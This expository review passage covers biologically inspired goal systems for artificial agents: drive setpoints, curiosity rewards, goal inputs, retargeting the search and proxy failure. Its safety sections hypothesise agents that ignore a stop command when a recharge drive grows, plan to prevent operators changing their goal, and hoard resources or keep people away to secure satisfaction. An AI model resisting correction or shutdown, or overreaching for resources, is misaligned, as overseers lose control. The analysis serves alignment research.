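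*From Vision to Decision* (Wang, Sebastián and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that comes closer to holding a chosen goal. It steers a drone with a circuit based on Sridhar and colleagues' model of how animals choose between targets. In the circuit's simplest form, each target has a group of units, and how strongly two groups support or suppress each other depends on the cosine of the angle between their targets. This is the formula for $J$ in Sridhar's model with $\nu = 1$. The user decides what counts as a target, for instance anything of a certain colour, and the circuit's activity comes to represent the chosen target.

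In simulations with identical targets, two conventional controllers got stuck between them in some layouts. A trained reinforcement-learning policy reached a target but tended to favour one depending on the order in which its input listed them. The circuit chose each about equally often, as did one planning method that needed at least a thousand times as much computing time per step. When Wang and colleagues removed the competition between units and steered by the camera input alone, the simulated robot headed between the targets. So the competition breaks the tie, and here the benefit does come from the mechanism borrowed from animals. In ten flights, a real drone also settled on one of two targets, first heading between them and then turning towards one at about the same place each time. But the researchers designed the circuit by hand, so these tests don't show that it would help an agent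 that learns.

### Whole agents

Some researchers have designed complete agents around a goal system. Three of the best-known designs differ in where the goal is and what sets it:

| Design | Where the current goal is held | What sets it |
|---|---|---|
| O'Reilly's goal-driven framework | Linked activity in several prefrontal areas | The agent, by weighing its needs against the expected cost |
| Verschure's Distributed Adaptive Control | A memory of action sequences that led to wanted outcomes | The robot's built-in needs |
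| LeCun's proposed architecture | Settings that one module gives to all the others | That module, under a fixed cost function |

O'Reilly's framework is the most direct attempt to model the brain, and researchers have tested some of its parts separately. In 2006 O'Reilly and Michael Frank built a network in which a simulated prefrontal cortex holds information and a simulated basal ganglia controls when to replace it. The network learned a task in which the last number shown, 1 or 2, determined which pair of letters to respond to. It had to keep the number in memory while letters appeared, much as an agent has to keep a goal. It learned about as well as standard recurrent networks, which shows that the mechanism works but not that it gives an advantage. Arakawa (2024) built a component for brain-like agents in *Implementation of a Model of the Cortex Basal Ganglia Loop*. In this component,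 the cortex predicts an action and the basal ganglia learn whether to allow it. Arakawa assumes that the prefrontal cortex supplies the goal.

Distributed Adaptive Control is the architecture with the longest record in working robots. Paul Verschure and colleagues have developed it since the early 1990s, and in 2014 Verschure, Cyriel Pennartz and Giovanni Pezzulo related it to goal-directed choice in mammals. The architecture has three layers of control above the robot's body and its needs. A reactive layer provides reflexes, such as turning away after a collision. An adaptive layer learns which sights predict the events that trigger those reflexes. A contextual layer stores sequences of sights and actions that ended well, and uses them to choose actions when the robot meets similar sights.

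The layered design draws heavily on biology, but in 2003 Verschure and Philipp Althaus changed how its contextual layer chose actions to make it consistent with Bayesian decision theory, which comes from statistics. Both simulated and real robots then foraged better than with the earlier version.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published his agent design in 2022 as a position paper without experiments. Its *configurator* adjusts the agent's perception, predictions and costs to suit the task, a role LeCun compares to executive control in the prefrontal cortex. An *intrinsic cost* module, which learning can't alter, measures the agent's discomfort, like pain or hunger. The agent uses a world model to find actions that should keep future costs low. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to divide a task into subgoals.

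Meta has since tested the planning part. In 2025 its researchers trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then trained a version of it to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the desired result, the robot chose the movements whose predicted outcome was closest to the picture. It could pick up and place objects in two laboratories it had not trained in. A person supplies this goal, as in the grid, and the system has no configurator or intrinsic cost. For picking and placing, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, which is the job LeCun had intended for the configurator.

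## How can biological drives guide an agent's training?

Designers can also borrow from biology by changing an agent's training reward without changing its architecture. Animals find food rewarding mainly when they need it, and many explore when they need nothing in particular. Artificial agents usually get a reward that keeps growing as they collect more of something. Researchers have tried basing the reward on several bodily needs at once, on curiosity, and on goals that the agents set for themselves. The trained agent may still pursue something other than its reward, as the agent that ran past the coin did.

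### Rewards with setpoints

If an agent earns a point for each unit of food, the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first, so the agent never has a reason to stop eating. A reward with a setpoint gives it one. Keramati and Gutkin, for example, reward the agent for reducing its drive, which measures how far its internal state is from the setpoint. Once the agent has enough food, extra food earns no reward, and eating beyond that is penalized.

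An agent with two needs also has to balance them. If food and water each earn a point per unit, ten units of food are worth as much as five of each, so the agent can ignore whichever is harder to get. *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) proposes penalising both too little and too much of resources such as food and water. For resources such as gold, which have no natural limit, each extra unit should bring less reward than the last.

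Pihlakas tested whether standard reinforcement-learning algorithms could learn from such rewards in a tiny grid world with 25 squares to move around in. In each of 100 trials, an agent trained for about a million steps and then faced new layouts. The table gives average scores:

| Task | Random moves | Best trained agent | Hand-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.90 |
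| Keep food near a setpoint | −90.75 | −90.68 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water near setpoints | −181.76 | −182.10 | 16.12 |

The best agents learned to eat almost perfectly, but they did no better than chance when given setpoints. Keeping the same layout throughout training and testing raised the best score for the food setpoint only to −72.91. The hand-written rules show that the task is possible. The average scores don't show whether the agents ate too much or too little, so they are not evidence that the agents were maximising food. The agents in ForageWorld did learn to look after several needs, though their reward only required them to keep each one above half.

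### Setpoints in a prompt

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) gave similar tasks to two language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described the task in the prompt and reported the rewards after each step, but did not train the models on these rewards. In one task, a model had to keep a randomly drifting quantity near 100 by adding to it or waiting. The model earned a point per unit added, but when the quantity was more than 10 away from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of that distance.

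Both models mostly managed this with one quantity. With two, they sometimes kept one near its target and drove the other up without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini increased the amount it added by about five units each time. Near the end it added 325 units and earned 325 points, but the quantity was then almost 11,000 above its target, so it lost nearly 110,000 points.

In another task, the model divided ten units between two totals at each step, both with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the first total for the last 90 steps. On the final step this earned 0.9 points, when giving them to the other total would have earned 6.3. It also lost 460 points to a penalty for imbalance.

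These models lost reward on a huge scale, so they were not maximising it. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its own earlier moves, but they didn't test this explanation. They ran each model only ten times per task, didn't report how often each failure happened, and used small models that are now old. Still, the runs show that a model can have a setpoint in its instructions without having it as a goal.

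### A module for each need

Zack Dulberg and colleagues found that an agent with several needs is more successful when separate modules each learn to satisfy one need and compete to control what the agent does. In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), they compared this design with a single network trained on one overall measure of how well it met its needs.

In a simple version of this design, each module assigns a value to every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the water module assigns 5 to walking to a pond and 0 to walking to a berry bush, while the food module assigns 0 to the pond and 3 to the bush. The agent goes to the pond. After it drinks, the pond's value falls below 3, so the agent goes to the bush.

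The modular agents kept their internal variables much closer to the setpoints and coped better when the environment changed or the number of needs grew. Dulberg and colleagues attribute this partly to exploration, because a module whose need is unmet keeps pushing the agent to try something else. This could help an agent balancing food and water, but it doesn't explain why Pihlakas's agents failed with food alone.

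Separate modules should also make it easier to see which need is driving the agent. But a need is not yet a goal by the four tests. The agent compares actions afresh at every step and never commits to reaching the pond, so it might turn back halfway if hunger and thirst were almost equal.

### Rewards for learning

A setpoint can't explain why animals investigate things that meet no bodily need. Gruaz cites evidence that babies who see a toy car appear to pass through a wall then prefer it to an ordinary toy. Gruaz also suggests that novelty and information gain are the two main axes of curiosity. Designers train a curious agent with an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent's own software computes from what the agent perceives, predicts or learns.

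The simplest version rewards prediction error, so the agent seeks out whatever surprises it. Unfortunately, it may then watch random static on a television forever. A reward for learning progress avoids this by measuring how much the agent's predictions have improved:

| What the agent watches | Earlier error | Error now | Reward for error | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random static | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
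| A new maze | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A familiar maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Designers often use curiosity to help agents find other rewards. *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2021) instead treats learning as a goal in itself. Its agent is curious when information is worth more than reward and seeks reward otherwise.

Curiosity can also affect how an agent uses its memories. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents that “Self-Reflect” Perform Better in Changing Environments* (2023) describes a training method based on studies of mice, called "curious replay", in which the agent practises more on its most interesting experiences.

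### A virtual zebrafish that gives up

Young zebrafish swim against a current to hold their position. In a virtual arena, experimenters can make the scene drift as if a current were carrying the fish backwards, and then stop the fish's swimming from changing what it sees. The fish struggles, gives up for a while, then tries again. In 2019 Yu Mu and colleagues found that certain neurons signal each failed attempt. Astrocytes, which are brain cells but not neurons, add up these signals and eventually suppress swimming.

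Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, designed an intrinsic reward that makes an artificial fish do the same. The agent has two models that predict what it will see next. It learned one while swimming freely, after which the researchers froze that model. It learns the other in the arena where swimming has no effect. Let $\epsilon$ be the mismatch between the two predictions and $\hat{\epsilon}$ a running average of recent mismatches. The reward is

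$$r = |\hat{\epsilon} - \epsilon|$$

minus a penalty for effort. Suppose the mismatch is 1 when the agent swims, because only the old model expects the scene to respond, and 0 when it rests. After a long struggle the average might be 0.8, so swimming earns 0.2 and resting earns 0.8. After a long rest the average might be 0.2, and now swimming earns 0.8 and resting 0.2. The agent therefore does best by alternating.

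The agent learned to alternate between swimming and resting within 10 million steps. Agents with four other curiosity rewards, including prediction error and learning progress, ended up always swimming or always resting. Keller and colleagues then matched each recorded brain cell to the artificial unit whose activity correlated best with it around the moments when fish gave up. The agent accounted for nearly all the variation in brain activity that a model could explain, given how much the fish differed from one another. It did better than an untrained network, agents rewarded only for saving energy or acting unpredictably, and statistical controls such as the average brain response.

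This is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers designed the reward with Mu's circuit in mind. The mismatch corresponds to the neurons that signal failure, and the running average to the astrocytes. The network has to track both quantities to predict its reward. The agent also had outside guidance when it learned its first model. The researchers rewarded it for regaining its position and then resting, so that the model would cover both active and passive behaviour.

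The training signal here is a change in mismatch, but nothing suggests that the agent pursues mismatch as an outcome. It has learned when to swim and when to rest. The researchers did not alter its internal activity to test whether it has anything more like a goal.

### Twenty objectives for a virtual fly

The zebrafish experiment tested a reward designed for one behaviour. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) tried 20 existing intrinsic objectives on a realistic simulated fruit fly. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven behaviours, such as walking forward, turning or grooming. After 50 million choices, the researchers froze the network and put the virtual fly on a ball in the dark, as an earlier experiment had done with real flies. In the real flies, activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether they would turn left or right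 8 to 15 seconds later.

The most successful objective, known as DIAYN ("diversity is all you need"), rewards an agent for having recognisable styles of behaviour. At the start of each training episode, the agent receives a random number $z$ from 1 to 50, called a skill. A second network looks at what the agent senses, $s$, and guesses the skill. If $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to the right answer, the reward is

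$$r = \log q(z \mid s) + \log 50$$

The reward is 0 for a blind guess, 3.2 for a probability of one half, and 3.9 for certainty. The agent therefore learns a different behavior for each number, such as circling left for one and walking straight for another.

The researchers trained a decoder to predict the direction of each turn from what happened 8 to 15 seconds before it. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

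| | From internal activity | From recent movement | From raw body signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | – |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 79.1% |
| Never Give Up, which rewards novelty | 65.4% | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| Untrained DIAYN network | 53.9% | 52.3% | 54.5% |

Nine of the 20 objectives produced agents that never turned or turned only one way. An agent trained with ordinary reward to approach a smell made 10,541 turns on the ball, all to the right. The DIAYN agent also came closest to matching the differences between individual flies, some of which strongly prefer one direction, but it turned less than half as often as the flies did.

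Kutscher and colleagues emphasise that the ratio of the first two columns is the same for DIAYN as for real flies. But the agent's body signals, before the network had processed them, predicted its turns almost as well as its internal activity did. The agent also kept one skill for each 30-minute run. If some skills produce mostly left turns and others mostly right turns, a decoder can predict most turns just by recognising the skill. The same problem affects the fly data, because one of the nine flies turned left 140 times and right twice. The researchers interpret the signal as a lasting strategy rather than a plan for a particular turn. Predicting turns within a single run would show whether the signal contains anything beyond that strategy.

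A fixed skill can't be the whole explanation, because another method that kept one skill per run reached only 52.7%. But the researchers trained each agent only once, so some of the differences between objectives may be due to chance. They also left out the reward that had worked for zebrafish, so it is unclear whether any one objective suits both animals.

DIAYN rewards an agent for making its skills recognisable. The trained agent has a set of habits and a skill number that selects one of them. Anyone can read or change this number, as they can the goal in a goal-conditioned policy, but it specifies a way of moving rather than something for the fly to reach.

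### Agents that set their own goals

*Autotelic* agents, from the Greek for "self" and "goal", choose their own goals and practise reaching them. In a system that Cédric Colas and colleagues introduced in 2020, a simulated partner describes what the agent has just done, and the agent recombines the words to invent new goals. An agent that has pushed a blue cube and grasped a red ball might set out to push the red ball. It learns from the partner's descriptions to judge whether it has succeeded, and uses this judgement as its reward.

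Many such agents choose goals by learning progress, as people seemed to do in the potion game. They use one signal to choose which goal to practise and another for reaching it. As with other goal-conditioned policies, the current goal is easy to read and change, but the goals the agent will invent later are much harder to predict.

Most artificial agents can only set goals of a simple form, such as reaching a place or matching a picture, but people's goals are more varied. In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) asked people to invent single-player games in a virtual room full of toys and furniture. They translated each game into a short program that calculates a score from the player's actions.

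Suppose the game is to stand in the doorway and bounce a ball off the wall into a bin, for one point each time. The nearest target state is "the ball is in the bin":

| What the player does | Target state reached at the end? | Program's score |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the ball in by hand | Yes | 0 |
| Makes one bounce shot | Yes | 1 |
| Makes three, then picks up the ball | No | 3 |

A target state describes only how things should end up, whereas a program can also specify where the player must stand, what has to happen along the way and how often. Because a program can keep track of the past, it can express "one or the other but not both", which a Markov reward could not do in the maze with two junctions.

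Davidson and colleagues then built a model that generates new games. It learned to tell people's programs from scrambled versions and searched for varied programs that scored well. Raters could not distinguish the model's games from human ones of a similar kind. The model captures which goals people find sensible, but the researchers did not train agents to play the games. A program would set only the agent's reward, so the agent might still learn a shortcut.

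### Social drives and a steering system

People's goals also come from caring about other people and what they think. Steven Byrnes, whose theory divides the brain into learning and steering subsystems, argues that AI researchers should study reward functions as carefully as they study learning algorithms. In essays from 2025, he describes two human drives that might be worth imitating, which he calls sympathy reward and approval reward. Sympathy reward makes another person's happiness feel good and their suffering feel bad. Approval reward makes it feel good when other people think well of us.

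An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains how the learned predictors in Byrnes's theory, which he calls Thought Assessors, could extend an inborn social response. Byrnes thinks laughter begins with an inborn circuit that responds to a little danger in an otherwise safe situation, such as tickling. Once a predictor learns to anticipate this response, a joke can trigger it too. A designer would give an AI system a similar steering part and similar predictors, and choose its inborn responses so that it comes to care about people.

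Some evidence makes this arrangement plausible. Young songbirds compare their own singing with a memory of an older bird's song, and their dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes. These error signals are suppressed when a bird sings to a mate. Reward in a brain can therefore depend on a learned memory and on social context. Asterisk also cites evidence that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the regions Byrnes assigns to steering, and that circuits in the hypothalamus help make isolated mice seek company. These findings fit the theory, but they don't show that Thought Assessors exist or produce sympathy.

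The proposal specifies how steering, learning and prediction fit together, but it does not yet include a formula for sympathy that a programmer could use. Such a formula would have to detect that the agent is thinking about a person, work out how that person feels and turn this into reward. Byrnes has sketched a hypothesis about how the brain might do this, but it is not a tested training method.

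Byrnes also expects advanced AI to learn continually and plan with a world model, as brains do, and doubts that language models will lead to it. According to Asterisk, his theory may have little to offer AI safety if he is wrong about this.

Even a working sympathy reward would only be a training signal. If the steering part recognised happiness by people's smiles, training might produce an agent that wants people to be happy or one that wants them to smile. Both agents would earn the same reward until someone smiled without being happy.

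## Would goal systems copied from biology make artificial agents safer?

Copying a goal system from biology might make an artificial agent safer in three ways. People could read the agent's goal and change it, the agent could reach a point where it has enough, and designers could imitate the way evolution shaped what animals want. Each has some support from animal research but faces a serious objection. The same features might also make an agent harder to correct or better at pursuing the wrong goal.

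### Retargeting the search

A fly changes course when researchers move the goal signal in its brain. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a similar intervention for advanced AI systems, called "retargeting the search".

Wentworth assumes that a capable agent will form an internal concept of something its designers would like it to pursue, such as what the user intends. He also assumes that training will produce a general-purpose search process, which can plan towards whatever target it receives. Researchers would find both and make the concept the target of the search process.

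If this method worked, it would solve inner alignment (getting an agent to pursue the target its designers chose) but not outer alignment (choosing a good target). Wentworth would not rely on the method for a superintelligent system, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* adds that the agent's concept of what people care about may be too fuzzy to use as a target.

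Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubts that capable systems will use a search that people can retarget. Considering every plan takes too long, so an agent might compare only ten. Its behaviour then depends mostly on the process that proposed those ten plans, and changing the target of the comparison would not change that process. Another participant in the discussion gave the chess program Stockfish as an example. It speeds up its search with specialised knowledge of which positions lead to a win, and that knowledge would be of little help if someone wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible instead.

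Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to any destination is a useful first estimate of how far away it is. He also argues that the human brain must contain a search process that accepts new targets, because people plan for unfamiliar tasks at work. But he concedes that people mostly act on stored answers without searching. This matters because a new goal wouldn't immediately change the behavior of a rat with a strong lever-pressing habit, for example.

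There is little direct evidence either way. *Searching for Goals* looked for a retargetable search in a small trained agent. The agent had goal-dependent reflexes that the researcher could partly redirect, but no long-range reasoning to retarget. Editing the maze network could also send its agent to a new place, though less reliably than moving the cheese.

Byrnes thinks retargeting could also work in an artificial agent with a brain-like planner. Its designers could assign high or low values directly to concepts in its world model. They would still have to decide which concepts to value, handle cases that a concept doesn't clearly cover, and keep the agent safe until it had learned those concepts.

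### When a goal input loses control

An agent with a dedicated goal input may not be controlled by it, because other parts of the network can learn preferences that don't depend on the goal. For example, a delivery agent might have its goal input set to "parcel" after training in which parcels were always at a depot on the river road. One part of its network could use the goal input to add 2 points to whichever road leads to the requested item, while another part, using values stored from past trips, always adds 3 points to the river road.

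While the parcels are at the depot, the river road scores 5 and the hill road scores 0, so the agent seems to be following its goal. If someone moves the parcels to the top of the hill, the hill road's score rises to 2 and the river road's falls to 3, so the agent still drives to the depot, which is now empty. An operator who checks the goal input will correctly read "parcel" but still won't know where the agent is going. Changing the input to "letters" won't help if the letters are also on the hill.

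Robots make this kind of mistake. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, tested six vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. When the researchers moved the requested object, five of the models almost always reached for where it had been in training. When the researchers left the scene alone but asked for a different object, the instruction barely affected three of the models, which still went to the place that the scene's original task required.

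The other three models responded to the instruction, but usually by going to the place where the requested object had been during training. One of them, $\pi_{0.5}$, made this mistake even though its attention to the object's name followed the object to its new position. Zhang and colleagues identified two pathways from the instruction to the arm. In one, the instruction helps the model find the object in the image. In the other, the instruction affects the movement directly. They blocked each pathway in turn and counted how often the arm reached the moved object in 200 attempts:

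| Pathway blocked | Reached the moved object |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Through the image | 0 |
| Direct | 64 |

The model was therefore using its visual input, but the direct pathway often overrode it. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts when the direct pathway was blocked. Both pathways send the arm to the same place in those scenes, so ordinary tests would not reveal the conflict.

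Zhang and colleagues used this result to correct the arm without retraining the model. At each step they compute the predicted movement $v$ with and without each pathway, which gives the contribution of the image pathway, $v_g$, and of the direct pathway, $v_d$. They then replace $v$ with

$$\tilde{v} = v + a\,v_g - b\,v_d$$

where $a$ and $b$ set the strength of each correction. Suppose positive numbers mean movement towards the object and negative numbers mean movement towards its old place. If $v$ is −2, $v_g$ is 1 and $v_d$ is −3, then with $a$ and $b$ both 1 the corrected movement is −2 + 1 + 3 = 2. In a larger test with moved objects, the correction raised the share of attempts that reached the object from 22.0% to 52.6%. This is a large improvement, but the arm still missed the object nearly half the time.

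### Why training allows it

An agent does not need to learn to use its goal input if the scene already reveals the goal. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a robot policy without instructions. On 24 tasks, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received instructions. But on tasks where the same scene could go with several instructions, it succeeded 9.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% with instructions.

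Let $v$ now stand for what the robot sees, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. The information that the instruction and the action share, beyond what the scene reveals, has an upper limit:

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \leq H(\ell \mid v)$$

Here $H(\ell \mid v)$ is how uncertain the instruction is once the scene is known. If each scene has only one instruction, this is zero, and the instruction can add nothing. If each scene has two equally common instructions, it is one bit. *APT (2026)* uses the same limit to show that a policy that ignores instructions can do almost as well in training as one that uses them. It argues that training will favour the policy that ignores them because it is simpler, though this doesn't follow from the limit alone.

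The obvious remedy is to train agents in scenes where different goals require different actions. Designers can also change the training objective. Lian and colleagues reward a policy for actions that reveal more about the instruction than the scene alone does, which raised success in an unfamiliar simulator from 55.2% to 66.5%. The method in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) discourages the network from relying on visual features that give away the task. Distant goals may need extra care. Zhou and Dong's *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) found that policies trained on them became less sensitive to the goal and more so to the present state.

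Reading an agent's learned values instead of its goal input would still not reliably show which goal it pursues. Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values, because a different part of the network chooses the actions. A readable goal is useful for safety only after tests have shown that the agent follows it even when its surroundings suggest a different one.

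### Enough is hard to define

A hungry animal stops eating when it is full, so an agent with drives that can be satisfied might also stop once they are. The strongest objection is that an agent can always become more certain of staying satisfied. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make a fixed number of paperclips. It can never be certain it has counted correctly, so it may keep using resources to check.

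Drives of the kind Keramati and Gutkin describe have the same weakness. Suppose drive is the square of the distance between a reserve $h$ and its setpoint $h^*$. If the reserve varies around an average of $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected drive is

$$E[(h^* - h)^2] = (h^* - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2$$

If an agent's reserve averages exactly the setpoint but has a standard deviation of 2, its expected drive is still 4. Halving the standard deviation reduces the expected drive to 1. The agent can therefore gain by building a backup supply, adding sensors or keeping away anyone who might interfere. Squirrels hoard food for a similar reason, even though they can eat only so much at once.

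One answer is to penalize the agent for each check that it is at its setpoint. Suppose being at the setpoint is worth 1, the agent is 99% sure it is there, and each extra check would cut its remaining doubt to a tenth. The next check is worth 0.009 and the one after it 0.0009. If the penalty is 0.001 per check, the agent checks once and stops. But the agent considers only the penalties in its reward, so if the designer leaves out harm to other people, that harm isn't limited. Allowing a range of acceptable values instead of a single setpoint doesn't solve this either, because the agent can still lower its chance of leaving the range, so the designer also has to specify how much risk of leaving it is acceptable.

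Several drives can limit one another, but they can also override a drive meant to keep the agent safe. Suppose an agent's drive to obey a stop command is 9 and its drive to recharge is $b^2$, where $b$ is its battery deficit. At a deficit of 2, the drive to recharge is only 4, so the agent obeys, but at a deficit of 4 it rises to 16, and the agent ignores the command and heads for its charger. A test with a nearly full battery would not reveal this problem.

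Giving the stop command absolute priority would bring back the problem of certainty, because the agent would use any amount of charge to make a missed command slightly less likely. Setpoints also help only if the agent has learned to respect them, and the agents and language models in the experiments by Pihlakas and Kuriakose often did not.

### What evolution did and did not achieve

Most people seek food, safety and company, and care for their children, even though the genome probably can't specify most human goals directly. Evolution could therefore be a model for designers who want to steer a learning agent with a few simple signals.

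The usual objection is that people pursue many things that don't help them reproduce, and some that prevent it. *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (Ainslie, 2024) explains that natural selection works too slowly to set goals within a lifetime, so it has to work through reward. Once conditions change, rewarding behavior may no longer help reproduction. Birth control, for example, can improve people's lives while reducing the number of children they have.

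Whether this counts as a failure depends on the standard, because inborn drives are fairly good at getting people to eat when they lack energy but much worse at making them maximise their number of descendants. Evolution had no plan to judge the result against. But a designer who rewards one thing because it usually leads to another faces the same risk, particularly if the agent's surroundings change after training.

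John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call this *proxy failure*. Their main example is from Hanoi in 1902, where French officials tried to control rats by paying for dead ones, and later for their tails. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, and some residents began breeding rats for the reward. If it takes two hours to catch a wild rat and one hour to raise a rat, breeding pays twice as much per hour, although it works against the officials' goal.

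John and colleagues argue that using a proxy is almost unavoidable. A regulator, whether a government or part of a brain, can't observe everything it cares about or predict every consequence of an action, and it needs a common measure to compare options. A proxy tends to fail when it affects which behaviours are rewarded or selected and can be increased without serving the goal. Complex systems usually offer many ways to do this. It can happen without deliberate cheating, because selection favours whatever raises the proxy most easily.

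Proxies don't always fail under this pressure. A proxy may have such a direct causal link to the goal that it can't be faked, or another pressure may act on the regulator itself. For instance, if female birds choose mates by a misleading signal, their offspring do worse, and natural selection acts against the preference.

### Addiction and competing drives

John and colleagues apply their argument to addiction. On their account, possible actions compete for priority in the brain, and dopamine is a proxy for each action's value. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so the brain overvalues taking the drug. With repeated use, the brain becomes less sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and other activities lose value. The theory fits what researchers know about addictive drugs, but dopamine's exact role in learning remains disputed.

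It is also hard to say when a strong preference is a failure. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy treated drug use as evidence of what the user prefers. Ainslie suggests that an addictive preference differs from a normal goal because it is temporary. Someone may want the drug when it is near and regret taking it the next day. This distinction helps identify addiction in people, but it would not detect an artificial agent that consistently preferred its proxy.

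Most people who know that heroin is intensely rewarding don't seek it out, because their learned goals, such as keeping a job, outweigh the prospect of that reward. A difference between a learner's goals and its reward can therefore protect the learner.

Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, reply that having several competing drives reduces the harm. The hypothalamus has separate circuits for needs such as food, water and mating, and the brain learns many further goals that serve those needs. Each is an imperfect proxy for evolutionary fitness, but together they approximate it better than any single one pursued to excess. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues see addiction as the system getting stuck on one goal.

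The simulations give this some support, since agents with separate modules for separate needs coped better when their surroundings changed. But diversity helps less when every drive relies on the same flawed signal. If drugs distort the common measure that the brain uses to compare options, as John and colleagues believe, adding more options would not remove the distortion. An artificial agent with ten drives that all depend on one faulty camera would have a similar weakness.

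### Would a committed agent resist correction?

People who have chosen a goal increasingly ignore the alternatives. An agent with this kind of commitment could also ignore a correction, even without aiming to avoid correction. If its memory for the current goal updates only when progress is poor, a new instruction that arrives while progress is good may have no effect.

Planning could produce a different kind of resistance. An agent that predicts the results of its actions may foresee that if its operators change its goal, the current one won't be achieved. If it ranks plans only by whether they achieve the current goal, it will prefer plans that prevent the change. A biological drive for self-preservation would give it another reason to resist, but isn't necessary.

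A designer could make an agent committed enough to ignore distractions but still let an authorised instruction replace its goal at any time. Whether this works would depend on the rest of the network, as it did for the delivery agent. Testers should therefore change the goal when the agent has almost finished, because people were most committed at that point, and check that the agent doesn't act beforehand to prevent the change.

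### Better pursuit of the wrong goal

Many of the brain-inspired designs described earlier help an agent reach goals, and most would help just as much with a bad goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective (2022)* considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world works and a separate model of reward. A better model of the world usually makes the agent more competent, but if the reward model is wrong, the agent becomes more competent at reaching the wrong outcome.

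Suppose the delivery agent has learned to head for the old depot and has a poor map. When the river road floods, it gets stuck, and its operators find the fault. A better map and a method for setting subgoals make the mistake harder to notice and more harmful, because the agent finds a way round the flood, perhaps through places where it shouldn't drive.

Some changes mainly make an agent easier to direct. One is training a robot to follow its instruction even when the scene suggests another task, but this also makes the robot more useful to someone with harmful instructions. Loop removal and hindsight replay help an agent reach its goals but don't make it more likely to have the right ones. Designers who copy a feature from biology to make an agent safer should therefore ask what the feature does when the agent's goal is wrong.

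### Minai's case for bounded alignment

The engineer Ali Minai argues in *Bounded Alignment* (2025) that nobody can make a generally intelligent agent perfectly safe. He thinks a useful agent needs autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and the ability to set its own subgoals, but that these same abilities would let it deceive people, disobey them or gradually lose its original values. He concludes that people should expect only that such agents' behaviour will almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, as they expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals.

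Minai recommends making agents more like animals so that people can understand them, and teaching them values in stages as their abilities grow, much as children learn. He contrasts this with the usual practice of training a powerful model first and correcting its behaviour afterwards. Ideally, an agent would find it "mentally intolerable" to violate or erase its values.

Values this deep would be welcome if they were right, but a serious obstacle if they were wrong. Minai also wants agents to tolerate correction, but he doesn't explain how to combine this with deep values. Biological drives wouldn't necessarily make an agent safer either, because in his account they are rooted in self-preservation and give rise to other drives, such as seeking dominance.

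The comparison with humans may also set the standard too low. If an agent acts acceptably 99.99% of the time and its copies take ten million actions a day, a thousand of those actions will be unacceptable. Human misconduct is limited partly because people have similar abilities and can't copy themselves, and Minai expects neither limit to apply to advanced AI. His paper includes no experiments, so its proposals for safer training remain untested. Its argument that perfect safety is unattainable is stronger, because no designer can anticipate every situation an agent will meet.

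### Does hand-built structure survive scale?

Richard Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform methods that rely on human knowledge of a problem. If he is right, developers may abandon a hand-built goal system when a larger network without one performs better.

The history of computer vision supports him. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* describes how researchers, inspired by discoveries about the visual cortex, built separate modules for tasks such as detecting edges and estimating motion. They hoped to combine these into a complete system, but the results were brittle and did not generalise. Minai, who wants agents to become more biological, acknowledges that the most successful AI systems are not based on biology and improve as they get larger.

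Some structure from biology has been useful. Convolutional networks, which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, apply the same small filters across an image. The visual cortex partly inspired this arrangement, but the networks learn the filters from data. The built-in structure became less of an advantage as training sets grew. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed that transformers, which have less visual structure built in, could match or beat convolutional networks when trained on enough images.

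The Transmitter still presents animals as a likely source of useful lessons about agency, especially about balancing competing objectives over long periods. It also warns against simply joining modules for perception, planning and action and expecting purposeful behaviour to emerge. A designer might therefore copy the general arrangement and leave the details to training.

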